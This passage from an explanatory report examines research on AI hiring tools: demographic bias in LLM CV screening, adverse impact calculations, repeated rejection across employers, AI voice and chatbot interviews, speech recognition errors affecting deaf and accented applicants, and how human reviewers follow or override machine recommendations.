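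Names were only part of the cause. The male versions also used words such as "decisive", while the female versions used words such as "empathetic". When the researchers varied the words and the names separately, the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in only some cases, and in those cases they explained between a third and three fifths of the gap. An employer that used one LLM for both tasks could therefore favour women for interviews and then offer them less money.

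The prompt also affects bias. In another experiment that Keita and colleagues cite, simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic details about the employer or job. The models then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points, four times the largest race gap that Gao and colleagues found.

Some apparent bias may come from the test used to measure it. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) covered hiring, lending and medical triage. According to Roy and colleagues, it found that ties and the order of the options could matter as much as the demographic differences it was trying to measure. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) added CVs with no name as a control and found an effect that a comparison between two names would miss. Some models scored CVs lower when they had any name on them, whether Black, Hispanic or White, and others scored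 them higher.

Most of this research uses American names and categories. Roy and colleagues describe the evidence from India as limited and mixed. One study found that LLMs shortlisted more people with dominant-caste names, but another found no significant effect from swapping names in interview transcripts.

A vendor's claim that its model "passed a bias test" is weak evidence unless the test used the same model, prompt and type of decision as the employer. Human reviewers can't make up for a missing test by reading more carefully, because they can't see a gap of two or three points between groups in any one CV.

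### Disability and age

Researchers have studied disability and age much less than race and sex, although the harm may be just as great. Keita and colleagues cite a review of experiments on employers published between 2005 and 2020, which found that discrimination against disabled and older applicants was at least as severe as ethnic discrimination.

*The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) tested how answers to the voluntary disability question on many application forms affect LLMs' choices between candidates with the same sex, race, qualifications and experience. The models consistently preferred candidates who said they had no disability, and were also less likely to choose those who declined to answer. Employers can remove this source of bias by keeping the answers out of the prompt.

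That is harder when the information is part of the CV. In an earlier experiment, GPT-4 ranked a CV lower when it included awards related to disability, even though an award should count in an applicant's favour. According to Keita and colleagues, instructions to be fair reduced the bias in that experiment.

The evidence on age is mixed. *BiasLab* (2026) found that nine of ten LLMs leaned towards older workers, but it tested them on general statements, such as whether organisations benefit more from hiring younger people, rather than on CVs. It also cites a study in which ChatGPT rated older men as more qualified but presented women as younger and less experienced. An average for all older applicants could hide this difference between men and women.

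One industry test found little bias. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, used an embedding model to rank 100 invented candidates for five jobs, then added signals of sex, age, disability, language or place of residence. The changes in score and in who reached the shortlist stayed within the limits the researchers had set. The test was small, and most of the researchers work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. The study is therefore stronger evidence that employers can run such checks cheaply than that these systems are fair.

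### Working out the adverse impact ratio

Paired-CV tests show whether a signal changes a decision. The adverse impact ratio instead compares results between real groups of applicants, whatever causes any difference. Suppose 1,000 people in group A and 500 in group B apply for a job, and the tool passes 300 from group A and 110 from group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio (B ÷ A) |
|---|---|---|---|
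| Applicants | 1,000 | 500 | |
| Passed by the tool | 300 (30%) | 110 (22%) | 0.73 |
| Chosen by reviewers | 60 (6%) | 22 (4.4%) | 0.73 |

The tool passes 30% of applicants from group A and 22% from group B, a ratio of 0.22 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 0.73, which is below the US warning line of 0.8. Reviewers then read only the applicants who passed and choose 20% from each group, so the ratio stays at 0.73. The tool's disparity carries over to the shortlist even though the reviewers have no bias of their own and haven't adopted the tool's. To equalise the groups' overall rates, they would have to choose 30 of group B's 110 remaining applicants, or 27%, while choosing only 20% from group A.

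A low ratio can arise by chance when there are few applicants, so analysts also check whether the difference is statistically significant. The usual test divides the difference between the two pass rates by its expected random variation:

z = (0.30 − 0.22) ÷ √(0.273 × 0.727 × (1/1,000 + 1/500)) ≈ 3.3.

Here 0.273 is the overall pass rate and 0.727 is the overall fail rate. A z of at least 1.96 counts as significant. With a tenth as many applicants (30 of 100 and 11 of 50), the ratio would still be 0.73, but z would be only 1.0. A small employer could therefore have a serious problem that this test can't confirm.

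The ratio also shows why a gap in percentage points can be misleading. Kline and colleagues' human baseline gives a ratio of 0.92, well above 0.8, although the experiment is strong evidence of discrimination. But Claude 3 Haiku's gender gap of 5.8 points gives a ratio of about 0.79, because the model approved only a quarter of applicants.

### Results for real applicants

Anzenberg and colleagues calculated these ratios for the roughly 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs on which they had compared Eightfold's Match Score with nine LLMs. They removed names, locations and other personal details from the CVs before running the models, but racial gaps remained. The ratio between the lowest-scoring racial group and the highest ranged from 0.64 to 0.81 for the LLMs and was 0.96 for Match Score. The gaps between men and women were smaller, with ratios of at least 0.85 for every model.

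GPT-4o passed 77% of Asian candidates, 69% of White candidates, 66% of Black candidates and 59% of Native American candidates. Its ratio of 0.77 is the Native American pass rate divided by the Asian pass rate. Dividing the Black pass rate by the White pass rate gives 0.96. The margin of error on the 0.77 was about 0.07 either way, so the true value could be above 0.8.

These were real people with different careers, so the comparison can't separate bias from differences in experience. The sample also came from Eightfold's own bias audit, another reason to be cautious about Match Score's advantage. But the results show that an employer can't assume a tool will produce equal outcomes once names are removed.

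A much larger set of real decisions supports the same conclusion. Bommasani and colleagues analysed 4.2 million pymetrics applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that pymetrics designed to measure traits such as planning, trust and willingness to take risks. The models were given no CVs or names, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model.

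When all positions were combined, no racial group's ratio fell below 0.8. The researchers argue that this is the wrong comparison, because US guidelines apply to each job separately. Stanford HAI gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose it recommends 60 of 100 Black applicants and 45 of 100 White applicants for the warehouse job, and 30 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 White applicants for the finance job. The ratio of the Black to the White recommendation rate is 0.95 for the two jobs combined, but 0.60 for the finance job.

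The table shows Bommasani and colleagues' results for each position. Some of the positions with significant adverse impact drew many applicants, so the share of applicants affected was larger than the share of positions.

| | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Group's applications that went to them | 25.9% | 14.7% |
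| Extra recommendations if rates had been equal | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The last row compares each group with the most-recommended group for the same position. Stanford HAI's summary says that 26% of Black applicants applied to such positions, but 26% is the share of applications, and the share of applicants was higher.

An employer can't work out which group a tool will disadvantage most by adding up separate results for race and sex. Half of Black women applied to at least one position with adverse impact on Black women, even though pymetrics recommended them slightly more often overall than Black men (53.0% against 52.0%). Kline and colleagues also found that a Black name reduced contacts more for women than for men, whereas Wilson and Caliskan's embedding models disadvantaged Black men most.

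Pymetrics scored games, so its results are not direct evidence of how often CV software discriminates or by how much. The data also end in 2022, before most employers could have used LLMs, and only 40% of applicants reported their race. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of validity, so they could not tell whether a fairer model would have been just as accurate. They also did not see whom the employers eventually hired.

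### When the same person is rejected everywhere

Many employers buy screening software from the same few vendors. Researchers call this an algorithmic monoculture and worry that it could shut the same people out of job after job.

About 534,000 people in the pymetrics data applied for more than one position. Of those who applied for four, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average in the data, only about 3% would have been rejected from all four (0.418⁴ ≈ 0.03). Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's actual rejection rate, and also found more repeated rejection than independent decisions would produce. Only 522 people applied for ten positions, and 4% of them, about 21 people, were rejected from all ten.

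Some repetition was automatic because 42 models served more than one company. More often the models differed but used the same game results, which pymetrics kept for 330 days. Someone who played badly once could have that result used in every application they made during that time.

Repeated rejection isn't necessarily a mistake, because an accurate tool would repeatedly reject a weak applicant, and so would ten good recruiters working separately. To show that shared software makes a difference, the researchers used Kline and colleagues' fictitious applicants as a comparison and found no more repeated rejection among them than chance would produce. But Kline and colleagues had designed those applicants to be about equally appealing, which removed the main reason separate employers would agree. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the repeated rejection among real applicants comes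 from the software.

A simulation gives better evidence that many of these people were not hopeless candidates. The researchers had pymetrics score 939 randomly chosen applicants with 495 of its models, and every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But people can't realistically apply for hundreds of jobs. When the simulation included only jobs related to the ones applicants had actually applied for, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

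*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether passing the screen matters much unless it leads to a job. An applicant is still unemployed after ten recruiters read and reject the application. But if the software has misjudged a good applicant, each recruiter who reads the application has another chance to correct the mistake. If ten employers use similar models and their reviewers read only the recommended applications, this applicant will never receive human review, even if all ten employers promise it.

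## Chatbot and voice interviews before a human interview

An interview lets an applicant explain what a CV leaves out, such as why a nurse spent eight months away from work. Employers with thousands of applicants can't interview them all, so some now use software to hold the first interview by text, phone or video. Experiments suggest the software can conduct these interviews at least as well as a recruiter for some entry-level jobs. There is much less evidence on how well the people it helps select perform on the job. The software also misunderstands some groups of applicants far more often than others.

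### Three kinds of tool

The simplest tool is a chatbot that asks the eligibility questions from an application form, such as whether the applicant can work nights, and applies the same kind of knockout rules. Buttons marked "yes" and "no" make errors unlikely. If the chatbot accepts free text, the software has to interpret it, and a nurse who types "renewal due Friday" when asked about a valid licence could be either accepted or rejected.

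Other chatbots ask open-ended questions and score the written answers for qualities such as communication or problem-solving. For example, a chatbot might ask an applicant to describe a time they calmed an angry patient.

Voice and video interview systems record speech and convert it into text. Some play set questions and record the answers with no live interviewer, a format researchers call an asynchronous interview. Others hold a conversation in which an LLM writes each reply from the transcript so far and a speech program reads it aloud.

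| Tool | What it records | What it scores | What the recruiter usually receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility chatbot | Answers to set questions | Pass or fail on each rule | A list of applicants who passed |
| Chatbot with open questions | Written answers | The content of each answer | Scores, often with the text |
| Voice or video interviewer | Sound, often video, and a transcript | Skills or personal qualities in some products, nothing in others | The recording and transcript, with or without scores |

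The score can be several steps removed from what the applicant said. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used at the time of the study. The platform transcribes each answer, and a language model turns the transcript into numbers that represent its content. Another model, which the vendor trained on more than 125,000 interviews each rated by two or three experts, then predicts a rating from 0 to 5. Every answer gets a rating for communication and one for another quality, such as adaptability, and the final score is an average. Tone of voice and facial expression have no effect because the model receives only the transcript. The score therefore estimates how expert raters would have judged the applicant's words, including the effects of their prejudices.

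### AI interviewers in the Philippines

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested a voice interviewer that doesn't score applicants. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for large US and European firms. Between March and June 2025, PSG received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. The experiment randomly assigned 40,103 of the eligible applicants to an AI voice agent and 13,557 to a human recruiter, and let the other 13,396 choose between the two.

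Human and AI interviewers followed the same guide, which had up to 14 topics, and could ask follow-up questions. Applicants then took a test of English and analytical skills. A human recruiter made the hiring decision in all three groups, so the experiment measures the effect of using AI to gather information for that decision. For interviews they had conducted themselves, recruiters used the conversation, its recording and the test scores. For AI interviews, they used the recording, the transcript and the test scores.

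| Share of all applicants assigned | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

Per 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about ten more offers, ten more people starting work and eight more still there a month later. All three differences are statistically significant. Of the PSG recruiters surveyed, 48% had predicted lower retention after AI interviews and only 13% had predicted higher.

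Of the people who started work, 82% stayed for at least a month in both groups (626 of 763 after human interviews and 2,172 of 2,653 after AI interviews). The AI interviews produced more hires with about the same retention, which is a good result because an employer that hires more people by lowering its standards would expect a larger share to leave. A month is a short time, but a revised version of *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) also reports no decline in the productivity of the workers hired.

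Jabarian and Henkel think recruiters made more offers because the AI gathered more useful information. Half of its interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. But recruiters cut short about a quarter of their interviews because the applicant failed some requirement, while only 7% of AI interviews ended that way. Another difference is that recruiters in the AI group judged applicants they had not interviewed. Some of the gain might therefore be possible without AI, if one recruiter held the interview and another judged the recording.

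Recruiters gave more weight to interview scores when a recruiter had held the interview than when the AI had. Among walk-in applicants, an interview score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 10-point increase in the chance of an offer after a recruiter's interview and a 7-point increase after an AI interview. Recruiters gave more weight to the language test after AI interviews.

Human review also took longer. For successful applicants who applied remotely, the median time from first interview contact to offer was 6.7 days with the AI and 2.6 days with a recruiter. The AI held its interviews sooner, but the whole process still took a median of 22 days, compared with 19 with a recruiter. Employers might be tempted to shorten the review, perhaps by giving recruiters a score or summary instead of the recording. The experiment provides no evidence that its results would hold with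 a shorter review.

AI interviews also do not save much money where wages are low. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview in the Philippines costs about $2.48 and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03, depending on the vendor's price.

Applicants refused to keep talking to a machine in 5% of the AI interviews, and the system failed in 7%. The comparison includes these applicants in the AI group, so the average gain already accounts for them. An applicant whose call crashed still needs another way to get an interview.

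*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment research, cautions that the experiment covered one provider, one labour market and one type of job. The type of job may matter most, because customer-service staff talk to strangers on the phone in English, so a phone interview in English is close to a sample of their work, while an interview about nursing is much less like work on a ward. PSG had no role in the analysis, but Jabarian, one of the researchers, took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the experiment ended.

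### AI interviews compared with CV screening

*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an AI interview helps recruiters choose better than a CV alone. The tool was made by micro1, a recruitment company where two of the four researchers also work. In the revised paper, 54% of the candidates who advanced after an AI interview passed a later interview with a person, compared with 34% of those chosen from their CVs. An early version of the result put the figures at 53.12% and 28.57%. It appeared in *Hiring with AI doesn't have to be so inhumane*, a World Economic Forum article that makes the case for micro1's tool.

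The revised figures come from 34,493 applicants for one junior software engineering job. The researchers randomly assigned 25,536 to the AI route and 8,957 to the ordinary CV route. Applicants on the AI route were invited to a 30- to 40-minute interview. For those who completed it, recruiters received a rating of each skill from "not familiar" to "senior", a score for signs of cheating, the video and the transcript. Recruiters chose 35 finalists from each route, and hiring managers interviewed all 70 without knowing which route they had taken. Nineteen finalists from the AI route passed, compared with 12 from the CV route.

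The large number of applicants makes this result look firmer than it is, because the pass rates depend on only 70 people. The difference of 20 percentage points has a standard error of 11.8, which gives a 95% confidence interval of

20 ± 1.96 × 11.8, or about −3 to 43 points.

Adjusting for differences between the finalists raises the estimate to 26 points and makes it statistically significant, but the true effect could still be far smaller.

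Another experiment in the same paper is more convincing. It covered 1,108 applicants for four kinds of technical job. All of them had completed the AI interview, but only some recruiters saw the resulting reports. Of the 140 finalists, 46% of those chosen with the report passed the human interview, compared with 29% of those chosen without it. Since everyone had taken the AI interview, the gap can't be due to who was willing to take it. Recruiters seem to have learned something useful from the reports that they did not learn from the CVs.

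Neither experiment shows that software interviews better than a person, because neither included a group whose first interview was with a recruiter. A recruiter who spent 40 minutes with each applicant might have learned just as much. Very few employers could afford that, which is the strongest practical argument for the tool. Aka and colleagues estimate that the AI route cut recruiters' work from 160 hours to 82 but took up about 4,170 hours of applicants' time, or 53 applicant hours for every recruiter hour saved.

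### Passing an interview and doing the job

Aka and colleagues measured whether a hiring manager approved of the applicant in a second interview. They did not observe how anyone performed at work, and a person can interview well without being good at the job.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a manager passes 70% of finalists who speak smoothly and confidently and 30% of those who don't, and that this skill has nothing to do with writing good software. An AI interviewer that favours smooth speakers sends the manager 100 finalists, 60 of whom have the skill. A CV screen sends 100 finalists, of whom 10 have it. The pass rates are

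- AI interview: 60 × 0.7 + 40 × 0.3 = 54
- CV screen: 10 × 0.7 + 90 × 0.3 = 34.

These match the rates in the experiment, yet both groups could contain the same number of good engineers. The real finalists probably differed in skill, since the AI interview included questions about the programming tools the job required. But the pass rate alone can't distinguish job skill from interview skill, and both stages are likely to favor some of the same traits.

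Later employment is a somewhat better measure. Avery and colleagues had both professional recruiters and the platform's software score 1,019 interviews for technology jobs in the US, then looked up the applicants on LinkedIn a year later. The software's scores generally predicted outcomes such as finding a new job or holding a senior one at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores did. A shortlist based on the software's scores would also have included over 10 percentage points more women. This is good evidence that the scores contain information about applicants. But most people get a new job by impressing another interviewer, so this doesn't show whether high scorers work better once hired.

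To check whether interview scores predict job performance, an employer needs records of the work itself, such as supervisors' ratings, errors or sales. It also needs to hire some people with middling scores, or it will have no one to compare with the high scorers. The productivity result from the Philippines comes closest to this test, but it compares two ways of interviewing rather than high scores with low ones.

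### Who chooses an AI interviewer and who drops out

When PSG let applicants choose, 78% of those who answered picked the AI. The share was 82% among people who applied remotely and 69% among those who walked into a recruitment office. According to Chicago Booth Review, the researchers suggest that applicants may have preferred the AI because they expected fairer treatment or a more standardised interview, or because it was always available.

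Convenience may explain much of this. Applicants could talk to the AI as soon as they were invited, while a recruiter had to find a free slot. The way PSG offered the choice may also have led more applicants to choose the AI, because the voice agent called those who didn't respond in time, explained how it worked and asked them to choose. All applicants also knew that a person would make the decision. The 78% is therefore evidence that many people accept being interviewed by a machine, but it is weak evidence on whether they would accept being rejected by one.

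People who chose a recruiter scored higher on the later tests. In English they scored 3.37 out of 6, compared with 3.14 for the others, and in analytical skills they scored about two points higher out of 100. The gaps are small, but an employer that offers a choice should not treat the two groups as interchangeable when it compares their results.

Applicants who completed a survey rated the AI and human interviewers about equally overall, though they found the AI less natural. After an AI interview, 3.3% reported sex discrimination, compared with 6.0% after a human one. Only 14% of those invited completed the survey, so these figures may not represent all applicants.

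Recorded interviews with set questions are much less popular. Avery and colleagues randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to different next steps. The completion rate was 85% for clicking a link to confirm interest, 68% for a live online interview with a person, and only 40% for a recorded interview, even though applicants could do the recorded interview whenever they liked. The drop was just as clear among applicants with a degree, so the recorded interview did not remove only weak candidates. Women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, although both were equally likely to click the link.

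Completion was 3 percentage points lower among these applicants when they expected software rather than a person to score the recording, a difference that could be due to chance. Requiring video as well as sound lowered completion by 6 points. In a separate survey experiment, people thought that a recorded interview was less fair and that the employer had probably invited more candidates to it. An employer could therefore promise human review of every recording and still lose more than half of its applicants at this stage.

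Length matters too. Only 25% of those invited to micro1's interview completed it. Aka and colleagues found little sign that stronger candidates were more likely to drop out, but dropping out was slightly more likely among women and with each extra year of experience. Recruiters did not consider anyone who had dropped out, so an applicant without 40 spare minutes, a quiet room or a good connection was excluded, with no record that the software had rejected them.

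### Accents and misheard answers

Every voice interviewer depends on speech recognition. Engineers measure its mistakes with the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) ÷ N,

where S is the number of words the software replaces with wrong ones, D is the number it drops, I is the number it adds and N is the number of words the speaker actually said. The rate treats every word as equally important. If a nurse says "I have never given a wrong dose" and the software drops "never", the error rate is 1 ÷ 7, or 14%, and the transcript contains a confession. In a conversation, the mistake can also shape what follows, because the LLM composes its next question from the faulty transcript.

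Speech recognition makes more errors for some groups than for others. The American Civil Liberties Union's legal filing *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) cites research in which several systems performed ten times worse for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, getting half the words wrong on average. It also cites studies that found more errors for Black, Latino and Indigenous speakers of English than for White speakers. Speech recognition has improved quickly, so an employer needs error rates for each group from the version it uses.

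Natalie Sheard's *Algorithm-facilitated discrimination* examines how Australian employers use AI in hiring. According to The Guardian, she interviewed 18 human-resources professionals, 13 of whom had used such systems. Participants told her that software could mistranscribe people who were not native English speakers or whose disability affected their speech, and then give them a low rating. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, two participants asked their vendor whether its product disadvantaged people with accents. The vendor replied that the AI was "really good at understanding accents" but provided no evidence. Sheard also pointed out that many systems are trained on data from the US, where the mix of accents is different from Australia's.

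Eighteen interviews are too few to establish how often this happens, but they do show how hard it is for a recruiter to notice. A low score for communication looks the same whether the applicant spoke poorly or the software transcribed them poorly, and the transcript will seem to confirm the score. Even an independent check can miss the problem. Aka and colleagues had an outside software developer read 60 of micro1's transcripts, and the developer agreed with 96% of the AI's skill ratings. But a reviewer can't tell whether a transcript is accurate without listening to the recording.

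Language can be a barrier before any transcription error occurs. SBS News' *'Algorithm discrimination'* reported concerns that AI interviews are harder for migrants and refugees who speak English as an additional language or have little experience with digital tools. A recorded interview plays the same question to everyone, whereas a recruiter can rephrase it or slow down when someone looks confused.

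### A complaint about a HireVue interview

The ACLU filed its complaint in March 2025 on behalf of a woman it calls D.K., who is deaf and a member of the Pawnee, a Native American people. She had worked five tax seasons at Intuit, which makes TurboTax, and received a bonus every year. According to the complaint, Intuit already knew that speech recognition could fail her. Its software had marked her down for departing from phone scripts that she had followed, because it could not recognise all her words.

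In 2024 D.K.'s manager encouraged her to apply for a promotion, and Intuit required a video interview on HireVue's platform. D.K. asked for a human captioner so that she could follow the spoken questions. The complaint alleges that Intuit told her to use the platform's subtitles instead, but that there was no option to turn them on. She relied on her browser's automatic captions, which made mistakes with complicated words. Intuit rejected her, and a later email advised her to "practice active listening".

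Both companies deny the allegations. HireVue's chief executive told HR Dive that the complaint was "entirely without merit" and that Intuit had not used a HireVue AI-based assessment. Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. The complaint states only that D.K. believed the feedback came from HireVue's automated analysis.

If HireVue is right, the claim that its software misjudged D.K.'s speech fails. The claim about captions does not depend on how the interview was scored. An applicant who can't follow a question may give a slow or slightly wrong answer, and even a conscientious person who watches the recording later would see a weak candidate. Human review can correct a bad score, but it can't recover an answer the applicant never had a fair chance to give. A fair chance requires another format, such as written questions or a live interview with a captioner, and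 the applicant needs to know about it in advance. The email inviting D.K. to the interview gave a contact for technical support but did not mention accommodations for disabled people.

### Coached and AI-generated answers

Applicants can also mislead the software. The platform that Avery and colleagues studied used five set questions for each job, such as one about a time the applicant had to change course during an assignment. Applicants got a minute to practise before recording an answer of up to two minutes. A minute is long enough to paste the question into an LLM and get a reply to read out. A system that scores only the transcript can't distinguish a recited answer from a spontaneous one, and it may give a polished but false story a higher score than a true story told hesitantly.

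Once a few hundred people have taken the same interview, later applicants can also find the questions online and rehearse. This helps people with time, money for coaching or friends at the company, and it weakens the argument that identical questions make an interview fair.

Follow-up questions make recitation harder. A conversational interviewer can ask which drug the nurse gave or what the doctor said next, although an applicant with a second screen may be able to get help with those answers too. Jabarian and Henkel list scripts and parroted buzzwords among the problems a voice agent has to withstand. PSG's separate test was a partial safeguard, and recruiters relied on it more heavily after AI interviews.

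Some vendors try to detect cheating directly. Applicants needed a score of at least 70% on micro1's proctoring measure to receive its "pass" label. Such a measure can wrongly flag honest applicants. If it treats looking away from the camera as suspicious, for example, it could penalise a deaf applicant who is reading captions. A recruiter who sees only the low score cannot tell why it is low, but one who watches the recording might notice where the applicant was looking and ask about it.

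## How reviewers respond to a machine's recommendation

An application that reaches a reviewer often comes with a score, a label or a place on a list. Experiments have found that reviewers sometimes accept bad advice and sometimes reject good advice, and that the same group of people can make both mistakes. The strongest recent sign that working recruiters correct a machine comes from a Danish company whose recruiters could also search beyond the machine's list.

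### Two opposite mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. The EU's AI Act refers to it explicitly (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). A reviewer who sees "not recommended" beside the nurse's name may treat the eight-month gap as the explanation and stop reading. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* warns that a score can anchor reviewers this way, so they look for evidence to confirm it instead of forming their own view.

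The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to reject or discount sound advice because it comes from a machine. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) cites research which found that recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI.

Counting overrides, the decisions in which a reviewer departs from the recommendation, can mislead an employer who is checking for automation bias. Suppose a tool assesses 100 applications, 80 of them correctly, and three reviewers each go through all 100.

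| Reviewer | Right recommendations overridden (of 80) | Wrong recommendations overridden (of 20) | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Overrides one in five at random | 16 | 4 | 68 |
| Overrides selectively | 4 | 10 | 86 |

The second reviewer overrides the tool most often and looks the most independent, but makes the results worse. The third overrides less often and improves them. What matters is how often a reviewer overrides wrong recommendations compared with right ones. If a is the share of recommendations that are right, r is the share of right ones the reviewer overrides and w is the share of wrong ones, then

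share of correct decisions = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w.

Human review improves on the tool alone only when w ÷ r is greater than a ÷ (1 − a), where w is the share of wrong recommendations the reviewer overrides, r is the share of right recommendations the reviewer overrides, and a is the tool's accuracy. If the tool is right 80% of the time, the reviewer must be more than four times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. If the tool is right 95% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely. A reviewer who improves the results of a less accurate tool can therefore worsen those of a more accurate one.

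Few employers can calculate w and r, because they don't find out how rejected applicants would have performed. Researchers can avoid this problem by using applications whose quality they already know, or by keeping the candidates equal and changing only the machine's recommendation.

### Biased advice about equally qualified candidates

Wilson and colleagues kept the candidates equal. They recruited people in the US through Prolific, a website that pays members of the public to take part in research, and analysed choices by 528 of them. In each of four hiring scenarios, participants read a job description and five CVs and had four minutes to choose three people to interview.

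Four of the five candidates had similar qualifications. Two were White men, and the other two were men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. Names and membership of student or ethnic associations signalled their race. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified and served as an attention check. The experiment covered eight high-paid occupations, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager, and eight low-paid ones, such as housekeeper and usher.

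Anyone who chose three qualified candidates had to take two from one group and one from the other, so a person with no racial preference would choose mostly White candidates about half the time.

The first scenario came with no advice, and the other three came with simulated recommendations, in random order. Neutral advice recommended one candidate from each group. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Moderately biased advice favoured White candidates about as often as three real language models had in a CV-screening simulation, or favoured the other group at the same rate. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant chose mostly White candidates.

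| Advice | Well-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 9% | 14% |

With no advice or neutral advice, participants' choices were roughly even, and the differences between those two conditions could be due to chance. When the advice was moderately biased, their choices matched the AI's almost exactly. For well-paid jobs, the advice favoured White candidates 74% of the time and participants did so 75%. Participants resisted severely biased advice slightly, but still followed it in about 90% of cases for well-paid jobs and 85% for low-paid ones.

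Biased recommendations could sway even participants who thought little of them. When severely biased advice for well-paid jobs favoured the non-White candidates, participants who called the recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to prefer White candidates than they were without advice. Participants who said the recommendations were unimportant changed their choices very little when severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but a great deal when it contradicted those stereotypes, perhaps because they did not recognise the latter as bias.

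The candidates in Wilson and colleagues' experiment were about equally good, so using the AI's advice to break a tie was reasonable. The harm appears only when many reviewers break ties in the same direction. Each participant saw each kind of advice just once, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people relied less on an AI's recommendations once they noticed it was biased. The new experiment is good evidence that reviewers can pass on an AI's bias, but it can't show whether the same people would have caught a recommendation for an unqualified candidate.

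The researchers also tested whether taking an implicit association test could serve as a safeguard. The test measures unconscious associations, in this case between race and social status, by timing how quickly people sort words and pictures into categories. Some participants took it before choosing candidates and the others afterwards. Those who took it first were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against the stereotype, such as Black candidates for well-paid jobs. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect overall, but none of the individual comparisons was significant, so the 13% figure is tentative. Participants' test scores did not predict their choices. If the effect is real, it may come from being reminded of stereotypes just before deciding.

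The experiment also differed from real hiring. Most participants were not professional recruiters, though hiring experience made no detectable difference to the results. They earned $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work, and the candidates were fictional. The researchers dropped 345 of the original 2,300 scenarios because participants had picked the unqualified candidate, and another 429 because of an error in the recommendations shown to the first participants. People who had to work with the new hire might read the CVs more carefully, although a recruiter with hundreds of applications might have less than a minute for each.

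### Better advice and less effort

Reviewers may also check less when they expect the machine to be right. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* gives a simple model of this. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to the reviewer, and the effort of checking an application properly subtracts 0.1. If a recommendation is 95% likely to be right, following it is worth 0.95 on average and checking is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the reviewer doesn't check and one decision in 20 is wrong. If the recommendation is only 80% likely to be right, checking is worth more than following, so in the model the reviewer checks, catches every mistake, and makes better decisions than with the more accurate tool.

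The model assumes that a reviewer who makes an effort always finds the right answer. To study real reviewers, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters from a freelance platform, at an average of about $40 an hour plus a bonus for accuracy. Each assessed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based on mathematical ability alone. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so each application had a correct answer.

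Recruiters received recommendations from a near-perfect AI, a stronger AI that was right about 85% of the time, or a weaker one that was right about 75%, or they worked without AI. They knew how accurate their tool was and got feedback on the first 12 applications. The results cover the other 32 applications and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| Advice | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
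|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 72% |
| Weaker AI (75% right) | 53% | 30 | 75% |
| Stronger AI (85% right) | 74% | 19 | 74% |
| Near-perfect AI (over 99% right) | 85% | 19 | 85% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the stronger one, a clear difference. But those with the stronger AI were not significantly faster than those with no AI, so the weaker AI seems to have made recruiters more careful, rather than the stronger one making them less careful. Recruiters with the weaker AI did not click significantly more often to open sections of the application, so it's unclear how they used the extra time.

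The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The one-point difference between the weaker and stronger AI groups could easily be due to chance. On a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, the weaker AI group did better, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant.

In the blog post *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) reads the same results in nearly the opposite way, arguing that recruiters overrode the stronger AI too often. It would have been right 85% of the time without review, but recruiters brought that down to 74%. Based on the published averages, they overrode an estimated 52% of the wrong recommendations (w) and 22% of the right ones (r). In every 100 applications, they corrected about eight mistakes and introduced about 18. They were 2.4 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, but with a tool this accurate they needed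 to be 5.7 times as likely to avoid lowering its accuracy.

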